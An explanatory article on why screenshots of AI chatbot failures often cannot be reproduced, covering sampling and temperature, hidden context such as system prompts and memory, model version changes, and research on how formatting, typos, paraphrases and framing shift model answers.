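# Prompt sensitivity and missing context in shared examples of AI failures

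## What does a model's answer depend on?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train it on a very large amount of text and then train it further to reply in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are products that run on such models. These products make mistakes, and people often post screenshots of striking ones. Others then ask the same product the same question to see whether the failure is real, and many get a different answer. This happened with a question about a car wash that spread on social media in February 2026.

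Someone who tries to reproduce a failure shown in a screenshot may not see it, even if both they and the poster saw the product working as it normally does. A model's answers vary from run to run, and the model works from much more text than the screenshot contains. People tend to suspect that the poster faked the screenshot or that the company has quietly fixed the fault, and either can be true. A turn is one message in a conversation, by the user or by the model. A prompt is the text a user sends in one turn. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, and the latest prompt may be a small part of it.

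### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Software first splits the context into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average token for Claude at about 3.5 English characters, so a 100-word reply is roughly 170 tokens. The model then computes a score for every token that could come next, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the next step as a weighted random draw. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete.

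The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many smaller ones:

P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Small uncertainties compound quickly because the probabilities are multiplied. If the most likely token had a probability of 99% at each of 100 steps, only about 37% of runs would take the most likely token every time. An early unusual draw can also matter a great deal, since every later token depends on it. For example, a reply that happens to open with "Yes" will usually go on to give reasons for yes.

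Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(score i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score j / T) over all tokens j

Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a teaching page, shows how temperature affects the probabilities of three candidate words, with percentages that match scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5 the first word's lead grows, with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 it shrinks, with 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. A higher temperature gives the less likely words a better chance but doesn't change the order of the words.

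A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the top-scoring token every time. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, traces this to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order is affected by how many requests the server handles together in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The scores therefore shift by tiny amounts as traffic changes, which can be enough to swap two nearly tied tokens.

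He asked one model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They were all the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". He then replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

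Both of those birthplaces are correct, so different texts can give the same answer. Whether this numerical noise can turn a right answer into a wrong one depends on how close their probabilities are. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise on several kinds of chip and found that it significantly affects tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, similarly reports that at temperature 0 the remaining variation is limited to the few items where two options are almost equally likely, whereas ordinary sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain.

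Ordinary sampling causes far more variation in a model's answers than the randomness that remains at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests to two small models. At temperature 0, about 24% of runs gave distinct outputs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, almost every run did.

Average scores can hide variation between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but for 10 of the requirements, the number of valid test cases differed between runs. A screenshot records one run on one item, where the result may vary more than a benchmark's average does.

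A person trying to reproduce a failure usually cannot turn off the randomness, even imperfectly. Chat apps normally offer no temperature control, and it is also disappearing from the API, the interface programmers use to send requests directly to a model. Users cannot set it on GPT-5. Pozo Ramos's programming reference entry *temperature* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's API rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that other values also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

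### What goes in besides the prompt

"Context" is a convenient word for several different things. Written out, with the settings added, an answer is a draw from

P(answer | system prompt, memory, files, earlier turns, last prompt, model version, sampling settings)

A typical screenshot displays the answer and one of the seven terms to the right of the bar.

| Term | What it is | In a typical screenshot? |
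|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions from the developer that the model reads first and the user usually does not see | No |
| Memory | Details that the product has kept from the user's past chats, along with the user's standing instructions | No |
| Files | Documents and images that the user has attached or connected | Rarely more than a file name |
| Earlier turns | Everything the user and the model wrote before the last prompt | Usually outside the frame |
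| Last prompt | The text that the user sent just before the answer | Yes |
| Model version | The particular trained model behind the product's name | Sometimes, as a label |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and related controls; here also the amount of reasoning a model does before it replies | Rarely |

The person who took the screenshot may not know everything the answer depended on either. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, describes a model's input as a list of messages, each labeled by source: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. A tool message might hold the results of a web search. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and some of the tool messages. Some models also write out their reasoning before answering, and users see at most a summary of it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the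 model to process, the software keeps the newest and most relevant material where it can and drops the rest, possibly without the user's knowledge. Even a screenshot of the complete conversation can therefore include turns that had no influence on the answer.

System prompts are longer and more specific than most users would guess. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation. Anthropic publishes one version per model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions for other chats. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt adds an instruction to keep replies brief, a list of words to avoid and a long section on copyright. It also has a slot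 for the current date and time, so the same question asked on two different days arrives in slightly different contexts. Anthropic's updates to the app prompt do not apply to its API, so someone who tries to reproduce a failure through the API is testing the model without those updates.

Memory differs from user to user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what the product can draw on, depending on plan and region: past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which a user writes once and which then apply to every chat. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which may shape the reply when they later ask what to have for lunch. Memory can also change the wording of a web search, and therefore which pages the model reads before answering.

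OpenAI introduced shared links, which let others open a conversation in their own browser, as a replacement for screenshots. A link can show more than a screenshot, but it leaves out the list of memories behind a reply. It also leaves out the sender's custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that the sender can limit a link to a single response, which omits the earlier turns, as a screenshot can.

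The last two terms in the formula change over time, often while the product name stays the same. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Someone who reopened an old chat to repeat a failure was therefore talking to a different model. Earlier that year, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2's default thinking time on three dates within four weeks, and one of the reductions was unintentional.

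An episode at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 shows how much these hidden factors can matter. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, complained that its answers had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes Anthropic had made to the product around the models. In early March, it lowered the default reasoning effort. Later that month, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. In April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and one of its later tests showed a 3% drop in performance from that line. Even with full access to the product, Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints at first, partly because the bug appeared only in those stale sessions and partly because unrelated experiments masked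 it. People who see only a cropped screenshot have much less information for working out what went wrong.

### Failure rate

Because a model samples its answers at random, asking whether it gets a prompt wrong usually means asking how often. The failure rate is the share of repeated runs, under stated conditions, in which the failure occurs. If someone sends the same prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation with the same settings, and the model gets it wrong three times, the failure rate is 30%. At that rate, a second person who tries once has a 70% chance of getting a correct reply, and someone who tries five times has about a 17% chance of getting only correct replies.

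Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If a model fails three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even a rare failure can become widely known. If 10,000 people ask a question that the model gets wrong 1% of the time, about 100 of them will have a genuine screenshot of the failure, and the rest will have no reason to post anything.

Developers sometimes ask a model the same question several times in their own tests. For o3-pro, a reasoning model from June 2025, OpenAI reported a "4/4 reliability" score, which counts a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. A model that fails a question 30% of the time would answer correctly in 70% of single attempts but pass only about 24% of these four-attempt tests.

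The words "under stated conditions" are essential to the definition because a failure rate applies to a particular combination of the seven terms. Changing the system prompt or adding an earlier turn can raise or lower the rate.

### Why a second attempt may differ

Differences between a posted failure and an attempt to reproduce it have three main sources. One is random sampling, which can produce different answers from the same input. Another is wording, since someone retyping the question from a screenshot may drop a comma or tidy the grammar and so send a different final prompt. The third is context, since the system prompt, memory, files or earlier turns may differ even when the final prompt matches exactly. The developer may also have changed the model or its system prompt in the meantime.

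A person who retypes a question into their own account can easily change all of these factors at once, and a single correct reply doesn't show which one was responsible. To separate them, the person has to hold some factors fixed while varying another. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* did this for chance and wording. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs from gpt-4o-mini rose from 24% with exact repeats to 57% with small changes to the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 9% to 27%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every output was distinct even with exact repeats, so counting distinct outputs could no longer separate the effect of wording from chance.

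At everyday sampling temperatures, it is useful to compare failure rates, but this takes more runs than people tend to expect. If the original wording fails in 3 of 10 runs and a retyped version fails in 0 of 10, the difference could be chance. When three failures fall at random among twenty runs, all three land in the same group of ten about one time in five.

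## How much do formatting and wording change the answer?

Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's output caused by rewording or reformatting the prompt without changing its meaning. The edit may be as small as an extra line break, or it may be a paraphrase, which asks for the same thing in different words. Researchers usually study prompt sensitivity with benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers. They give a model several versions of the same questions and compare its accuracy, the share it gets right, across versions.

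As with repeated runs, individual answers can change while average accuracy holds steady. A change in formatting or wording that has little effect on a model's overall score could therefore still change the answer in a screenshot.

### Early studies

Some of the first evidence came from few-shot prompts, in which the user shows the model a few worked examples and then a new case to complete. In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that the order of the examples influences the output. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout. Their rules allowed changes to the capital letters in a label, the separator after it, the spacing between parts and the numbering of lists. The words stayed the same. One layout in their paper looks like this, with `<text>` standing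 for the passage or the answer:

```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>
```

The same rules allow an equivalent layout with different capitals and a line break in place of the two bars:

```
PASSAGE: <text>
ANSWER: <text>
```

They tried layouts like these on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, was 76 percentage points more accurate with one layout than with another.

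Most gaps were far smaller, with a median spread of 7.5 points across the models and numbers of examples tested. This spread is the gap between the best and worst of ten random layouts, so two random layouts would usually differ by less, and testing more layouts could reveal wider gaps. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples, and after instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests.

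No layout was best for every model, which made comparisons between models unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under another about 14% of the time. Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar problem with wording in a large 2024 study, where paraphrasing the instructions changed accuracy significantly and reordered the model rankings.

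### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Those models are now several generations old. *Brittlebench*, an October 2026 study from Meta by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six models whose weights anyone can download. The questions came mainly from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so it did little reasoning before answering.

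The researchers altered the prompts in four ways. For each kind of change, the table shows how many accuracy points four of the models lost between the original prompt and the lowest-scoring altered version, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted small words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
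| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | Synonyms, a different sentence structure or free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The researchers counted a change as keeping the meaning if the right answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. They had a model check 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes, and it found five that had lost something essential. One type of failure occurred when the software split a phrase such as "greater than". Three human experts labeled a smaller sample, and the model's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time.

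Claude and GPT-5 lost the most accuracy from word-level changes, but the software that made these changes damaged the text heavily. One routine gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, and another gave each character a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten spaces. Someone who drops a comma while retyping a question does far less damage. On the two open models that the researchers tested with varying numbers of typos, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos accumulated, so a single typo should lower accuracy much less than the table suggests.

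Paraphrases hardly affected Claude's average score, but they lowered GPT-5's more than padding or added text did. GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting may be part of the reason. Romanou and colleagues treat their GPT-5 results as a lower bound on how well it copes with altered prompts. When they had Claude write out its reasoning first, it got more questions right overall, but the average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

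Paraphrasing hurt most models' performance only slightly, but this may not hold when people reword questions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. They cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who found that performance dropped consistently when people reworded the instructions. A person retyping a question may also change several things at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, some combinations cut its accuracy on MMLU by about 45%, far more than any single change did.

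Rankings remained fragile too. One change to the prompts was enough to reorder the six open models in 63% of cases.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model can get a question wrong because the question is too hard for it in any form, or because of the way someone worded it. Romanou and colleagues separated these two cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then:

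Var(Y) = variance between questions of each question's average score + average, over all questions, of the variance between versions of the same question

The term before the plus sign is item difficulty, which is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The term after the plus sign is the prompt effect, which is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Dividing the prompt effect by the total gives a brittleness score between 0 and 1.

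Suppose models A and B both score 50% on every version of a benchmark. Model A always gets the same half of the questions right, so all of its variance comes from item difficulty, its brittleness is 0, and its failures would recur under any wording. Model B gets each question right in half of the versions and wrong in the other half, so its brittleness is 1 and any given failure would disappear in half of the versions.

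For most of the open models, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance. Claude and GPT-5 had less total variance, but more than about 25% of it still came from the prompt. A hypothetical model with 90% accuracy would have a brittleness (the prompt's share of the variance) of 25% if it got 9% of the questions right in exactly half of their versions and was either always right or always wrong on each of the others.

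These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version of each question only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance. Chance is a bigger problem for GPT-5, which has no temperature setting, than for Claude, which ran at temperature 0. It has less effect on the accuracy losses in the table, since lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out over many questions. It can still inflate those losses slightly, because the table reports the lowest-scoring change of each kind, and the lowest of several scores tends to include some bad luck.

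### Consistency on simple questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on questions much closer to the ones people share. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, collected popular posts from X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes, then wrote fresh questions on similar skills, such as counting, basic arithmetic, logic and reading details in a picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them.

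Every question on the exam had to be easy for a person and simple to explain, and a leading model's failure on it had to be surprising. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore favors questions that models tend to get wrong, so its scores don't represent performance on simple questions in general.

The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four related questions. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) also describes a much stricter score, which gives a model credit for a family only if it gets all four questions right across repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 86% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

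Chance alone could account for a drop of this size. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get four in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. The strict score also covers more than paraphrases, because the related questions can differ in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model that counts four mugs correctly and then miscounts a different set was given a new problem, even though a person would find both equally easy.

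The exam is better evidence of how often leading models still fail at simple tasks than of how much wording matters. Errors in perceiving an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text errors. Since 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, the 86% figure probably understates how consistent the best models are on text alone. In a group of 12 models that included smaller, faster ones, the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so a failure from a company's fast model may be weak evidence about its best one.

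### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method for multiple-choice questions doesn't have the model write a reply, but instead counts the option label it rates most probable as the next token as its answer. A chat model that would normally begin with "The answer is" may give every label a low probability, and the most probable label can then differ from the answer it would have written. Other methods search a written reply for an exact pattern and mark a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected form.

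To test this, Hua and colleagues wrote 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the answer labels and the request for a reply. They ran seven models on six benchmarks and scored the results in two ways, by the usual rigid rules and with another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. The judge was given the question and checked whether the model's reply meant the same as the correct answer.

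The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small model from Google, on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the rate expected from random guessing with four options, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was 28 percentage points. With the judge, the average accuracy was about 90% and the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

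Model rankings also became steadier. On the same benchmark, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order every time. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results. A rule-based method also did so on a mathematics benchmark where the rules could recognize two different expressions as equal, so the improvement came from careful marking and did not require a model as the judge.

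The objection applies directly to Sclar and colleagues, whose main results rely on the probabilities of the answer options. Hua and colleagues did not test LLaMA-2-13B, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the 76-point gap would remain with better scoring. The objection applies less to *Brittlebench*, where models write out a reply and mark their chosen letter with a tag. But the software reads only that tag, so a correct reply without one may still lose credit.

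Shared screenshots avoid this problem because a person reads the reply and can recognize a right answer in any form. For screenshots, it matters more how often the answer itself changes from right to wrong, and Hua and colleagues also collected data on that.

### Stable averages and changing answers

To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. They then counted the questions on which all 12 answers got the same verdict, right or wrong.

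| Benchmark | Type of question | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Science, multiple choice | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Science, multiple choice | 80% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | Questions about long stories | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Very hard science, multiple choice | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

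Hua and colleagues see the 73% as further evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. That is a fair reading for someone comparing average scores, but someone interested in a single question should know that 80 of the 300 were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Sampling cannot explain those changes, since the models always output the most probable token, although small numerical noise in the servers' arithmetic may have contributed.

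The average can stay very stable despite these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 140 of them, matching the 14% that changed for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, come out right or wrong like independent coin tosses under each template. If the other 860 never change, the number of right answers would typically move by only about six from one template to the next, or 0.6 percentage points. That is close to the half-point standard deviation that Hua and colleagues measured.

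Although 27% of questions had mixed verdicts, a person who tries just one new wording is less likely than that to get a different verdict, because a single odd result out of 12 makes a question count as mixed. Two templates chosen at random would disagree on about 4% of all questions if every mixed question had split 11 to 1, and on about 15% if every one had split 6 to 6. The true figure for this sample is between the two.

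Sensitive questions are probably more common among shared failures than in a benchmark, though, because a benchmark also includes questions that the model answers correctly under every wording. Shared failures come only from questions the model always gets wrong or questions on which its answer varies. The hardest material also changed most, with mixed verdicts on nearly half of the GPQA questions.

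Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to chatbots today. The templates changed only the instructions around each question, whereas people who retype a question from a screenshot often reword it. The models were also small or fast ones from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may change their verdicts less often on the same questions. Even for newer models, though, a steady benchmark score does not establish that any particular answer is steady.

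### Opinion and value questions

Posts that accuse a chatbot of political bias often rest on its answer to an opinion question, which has no answer key. Several groups, including Röttger and colleagues in 2024, reported that models' answers to political and value surveys shift with how a question is framed and which options the model must choose from. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compared such questions directly with factual ones.

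The researchers used three factual benchmarks and three collections of opinion items, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered at temperature 0 and had to choose one of the listed options. The researchers measured each item's consistency as the share of its versions that produced the most common answer. If nine of ten versions led to "agree", the consistency was 0.9.

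| Kind of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Opinion answers were less consistent than factual ones under every kind of change, averaging 0.787 overall compared with 0.849. Changes to how the options appeared account for most of that difference. Under the four changes to wording and spelling, the gap was between 0.005 and 0.05. Part of the difference may reflect the scoring, since a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change, just as a move to "disagree" does.

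The option-order results call for particular caution. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substituted labels to the original options, but for reordered options they mention only tracking the correct answer, and opinion questions don't have one. If the software compared the letters rather than the text of the options, a model that gave the same opinion each time would look inconsistent. Without the option-order results, the averages rise to about 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions.

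*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found even less sensitivity to wording. Eight of nine models gave the same answers to value questions 100% of the time when the questions were paraphrased. The ninth, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and human respondents about 85%. Presentation also affects people's answers. Reversing the options in an American survey question about attention to politics reduced the share of people who chose one of the end options by about 4.4 percentage points.

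A model can repeat its answers consistently and still express contradictory views. Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but it contradicted itself about 21% of the time on personality items that stated opposite things. A post showing a model agreeing with a political statement would be more informative if it also showed the model's reply to the opposite statement.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, surveyed eight recent models on beliefs such as whether the world is good or safe. Each model's scores for those beliefs were similar across repeated runs. But a 171-word system prompt about mindfulness and care for others shifted the models' answers on more than half of the positions in a second, broader survey.

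Translation is another way to ask the same thing in different words. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in English and in Chinese. Most models gave closely matching results across repeated runs in one language, but switching languages raised some scores and lowered others. It also affected whether the models answered at all. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, gave no usable answer to 34% of the items in English, compared with 6% in Chinese.

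## Why does a change that keeps the meaning change the answer?

### Close calls

Like the numerical noise in a server's arithmetic, a small change to a prompt is most likely to flip an answer when the model was already close to giving a different one. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, log-odds measure how close it was. They are the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, and at a temperature of 1 they equal the difference between the two scores that go into softmax:

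log-odds of A = ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = score A − score B

When the log-odds of A over B are 0, the two answers are equally likely, and above 0, A is more likely. Suppose a format change lowers the log-odds of A by 0.8. If they started at +0.4, they end at −0.4, so the probability of A drops from 60% to 40% and B becomes the more likely answer. If they started at +4, they end at +3.2, and the probability of A only drops from 98% to 96%.

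At temperature 0, the first model would switch from A to B in almost every run, and the second would never switch. With ordinary sampling, the first model would give both answers under both formats, but in different proportions. The second would give B about twice as often as before, but 4% of the time is still too rare for most people to notice in a few attempts.

The most likely answer changes only when the log-odds cross zero. That is arithmetic, but the evidence that sensitive questions tend to have log-odds near zero is less direct. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, altered the inputs to six models and measured how often the predictions differed from the most common one. Predictions varied more when the software drew at random from the top few tokens than when it always took the top one. Lu and colleagues inferred that the possible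 answers to sensitive questions have similar probabilities. However, their automatic alterations could also change what an input meant. In later tests of the car wash question, researchers measured the log-odds directly.

Close scores help explain why some answers flip and others don't, but not why a change that keeps the meaning moves the scores at all.

### Different tokens

A model receives text as a number for each token, not as letters, and has to learn from its training text that two tokens mean nearly the same thing. In many models, "answer", "Answer" and "ANSWER" are different tokens or sequences of tokens, and a space before a word can also change its token. Models also split words differently. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B has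 a single token for the whole word.

Typos are more disruptive because they often break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard, as in "expkains", or by swapping one pair of adjacent letters, as in "meltde". The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks that cover reading, common sense and school mathematics.

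| Model | Original | Neighboring-key typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning than without it, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. But they tested only 100 questions per benchmark, and the pattern was uneven. On a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, neighboring-key typos lowered accuracy by 16 points without reasoning and by 8 with it. A safer conclusion is that reasoning did not reliably protect the model. *Brittlebench* similarly found that written reasoning gave Claude little protection.

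Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the fragments. They argue that the model loses the familiar token for the word and that the fragments draw attention away from the rest of the question. Attention is the calculation that sets how much each token influences the processing of the others. In one mathematics problem, typos raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, the fragments took up 67% of the attention, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4. The researchers could measure attention only on open models, so the explanation remains untested for GPT-5.4.

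Several of their experiments support this account. Filler words such as "um" made prompts longer but hardly affected accuracy, so length alone did not explain the errors. Across 4,160 cases that the open models had answered correctly before the typos, heavier fragmentation was associated with more wrong answers. When the researchers ran misspelled mathematics problems using the attention pattern from the clean version, accuracy became clearly worse in three of four models, presumably because attention went to the right places but the words there were still garbled. Restoring the clean tokens' representations as well recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models.

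Word fragmentation explains other results less well. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B that matched prompts for length, accuracy was 64.2% with typos from hitting a neighboring key and 66.2% with harmless padding, a small gap for 500 questions. Swapped letters split words as much as those typos did, but accuracy was 68.2%, higher than with padding. On a larger Llama model, errors that imitated a scanner misreading letters split words even more than typos did, but had little effect on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen such fragments often enough in training.

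In the mathematics problems, when swapped characters affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when these typos left the numbers unchanged. But changing 24 to 42 creates a different problem with a different answer. A model that solved the altered problem correctly would still be marked wrong, so part of the measured loss is not prompt sensitivity.

### Early words in the reply

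Tokenization explains less about paraphrases, which usually replace ordinary words with other ordinary words. A paraphrase can still change the probabilities of the reply's first few words, which affect the rest of the reply just as an unlikely word sampled early does.

Suppose a model recommends A 95% of the time when its answer opens with "Yes" and 5% of the time when it opens with "No". A rewording that lowers the chance of opening with "Yes" from 60% to 40% then lowers the chance of recommending A by almost as much, from 59% to 41%. If the opening mattered much less, with rates of 55% and 45%, the same rewording would lower the chance of recommending A only from 51% to 49%.

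This mechanism follows from how models generate text, but there is little direct evidence of how much prompt sensitivity it accounts for. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, discusses it when explaining a choice of measurement. A common way to compare two prompts is to supply the correct answer one token at a time and check the model's probabilities at each step. Sadrieh warns that this can make a model look more consistent than it is, because it hides differences that build up when the model continues from its own earlier words. This is a reason to expect early commitment to matter, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

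A model that reasons before it answers doesn't have to commit to an answer in its first word, and it may correct an early mistake. But its output is longer, so there are more points at which two runs can diverge. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4's reasoning carried early misreadings forward, but they could not check this because they saw only its final answers.

### Distances between hidden states

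Two studies from 2026 looked for the cause in the model's internal calculations. At each layer of calculation, the model represents the prompt by long lists of numbers called hidden states. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the log probability of an answer as a function of a hidden state, h. They apply a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function with a straight line near one point. For two prompts with hidden states h₀ and h₁, this gives an approximate upper limit:

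|change in log P(answer)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes with the hidden state, and the other factor is the distance between the two hidden states. If either were close to zero, rewording the prompt could hardly change the answer's probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the upper limit from rising. Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then replaced words.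 This order fits the idea that broken tokens do the most harm.

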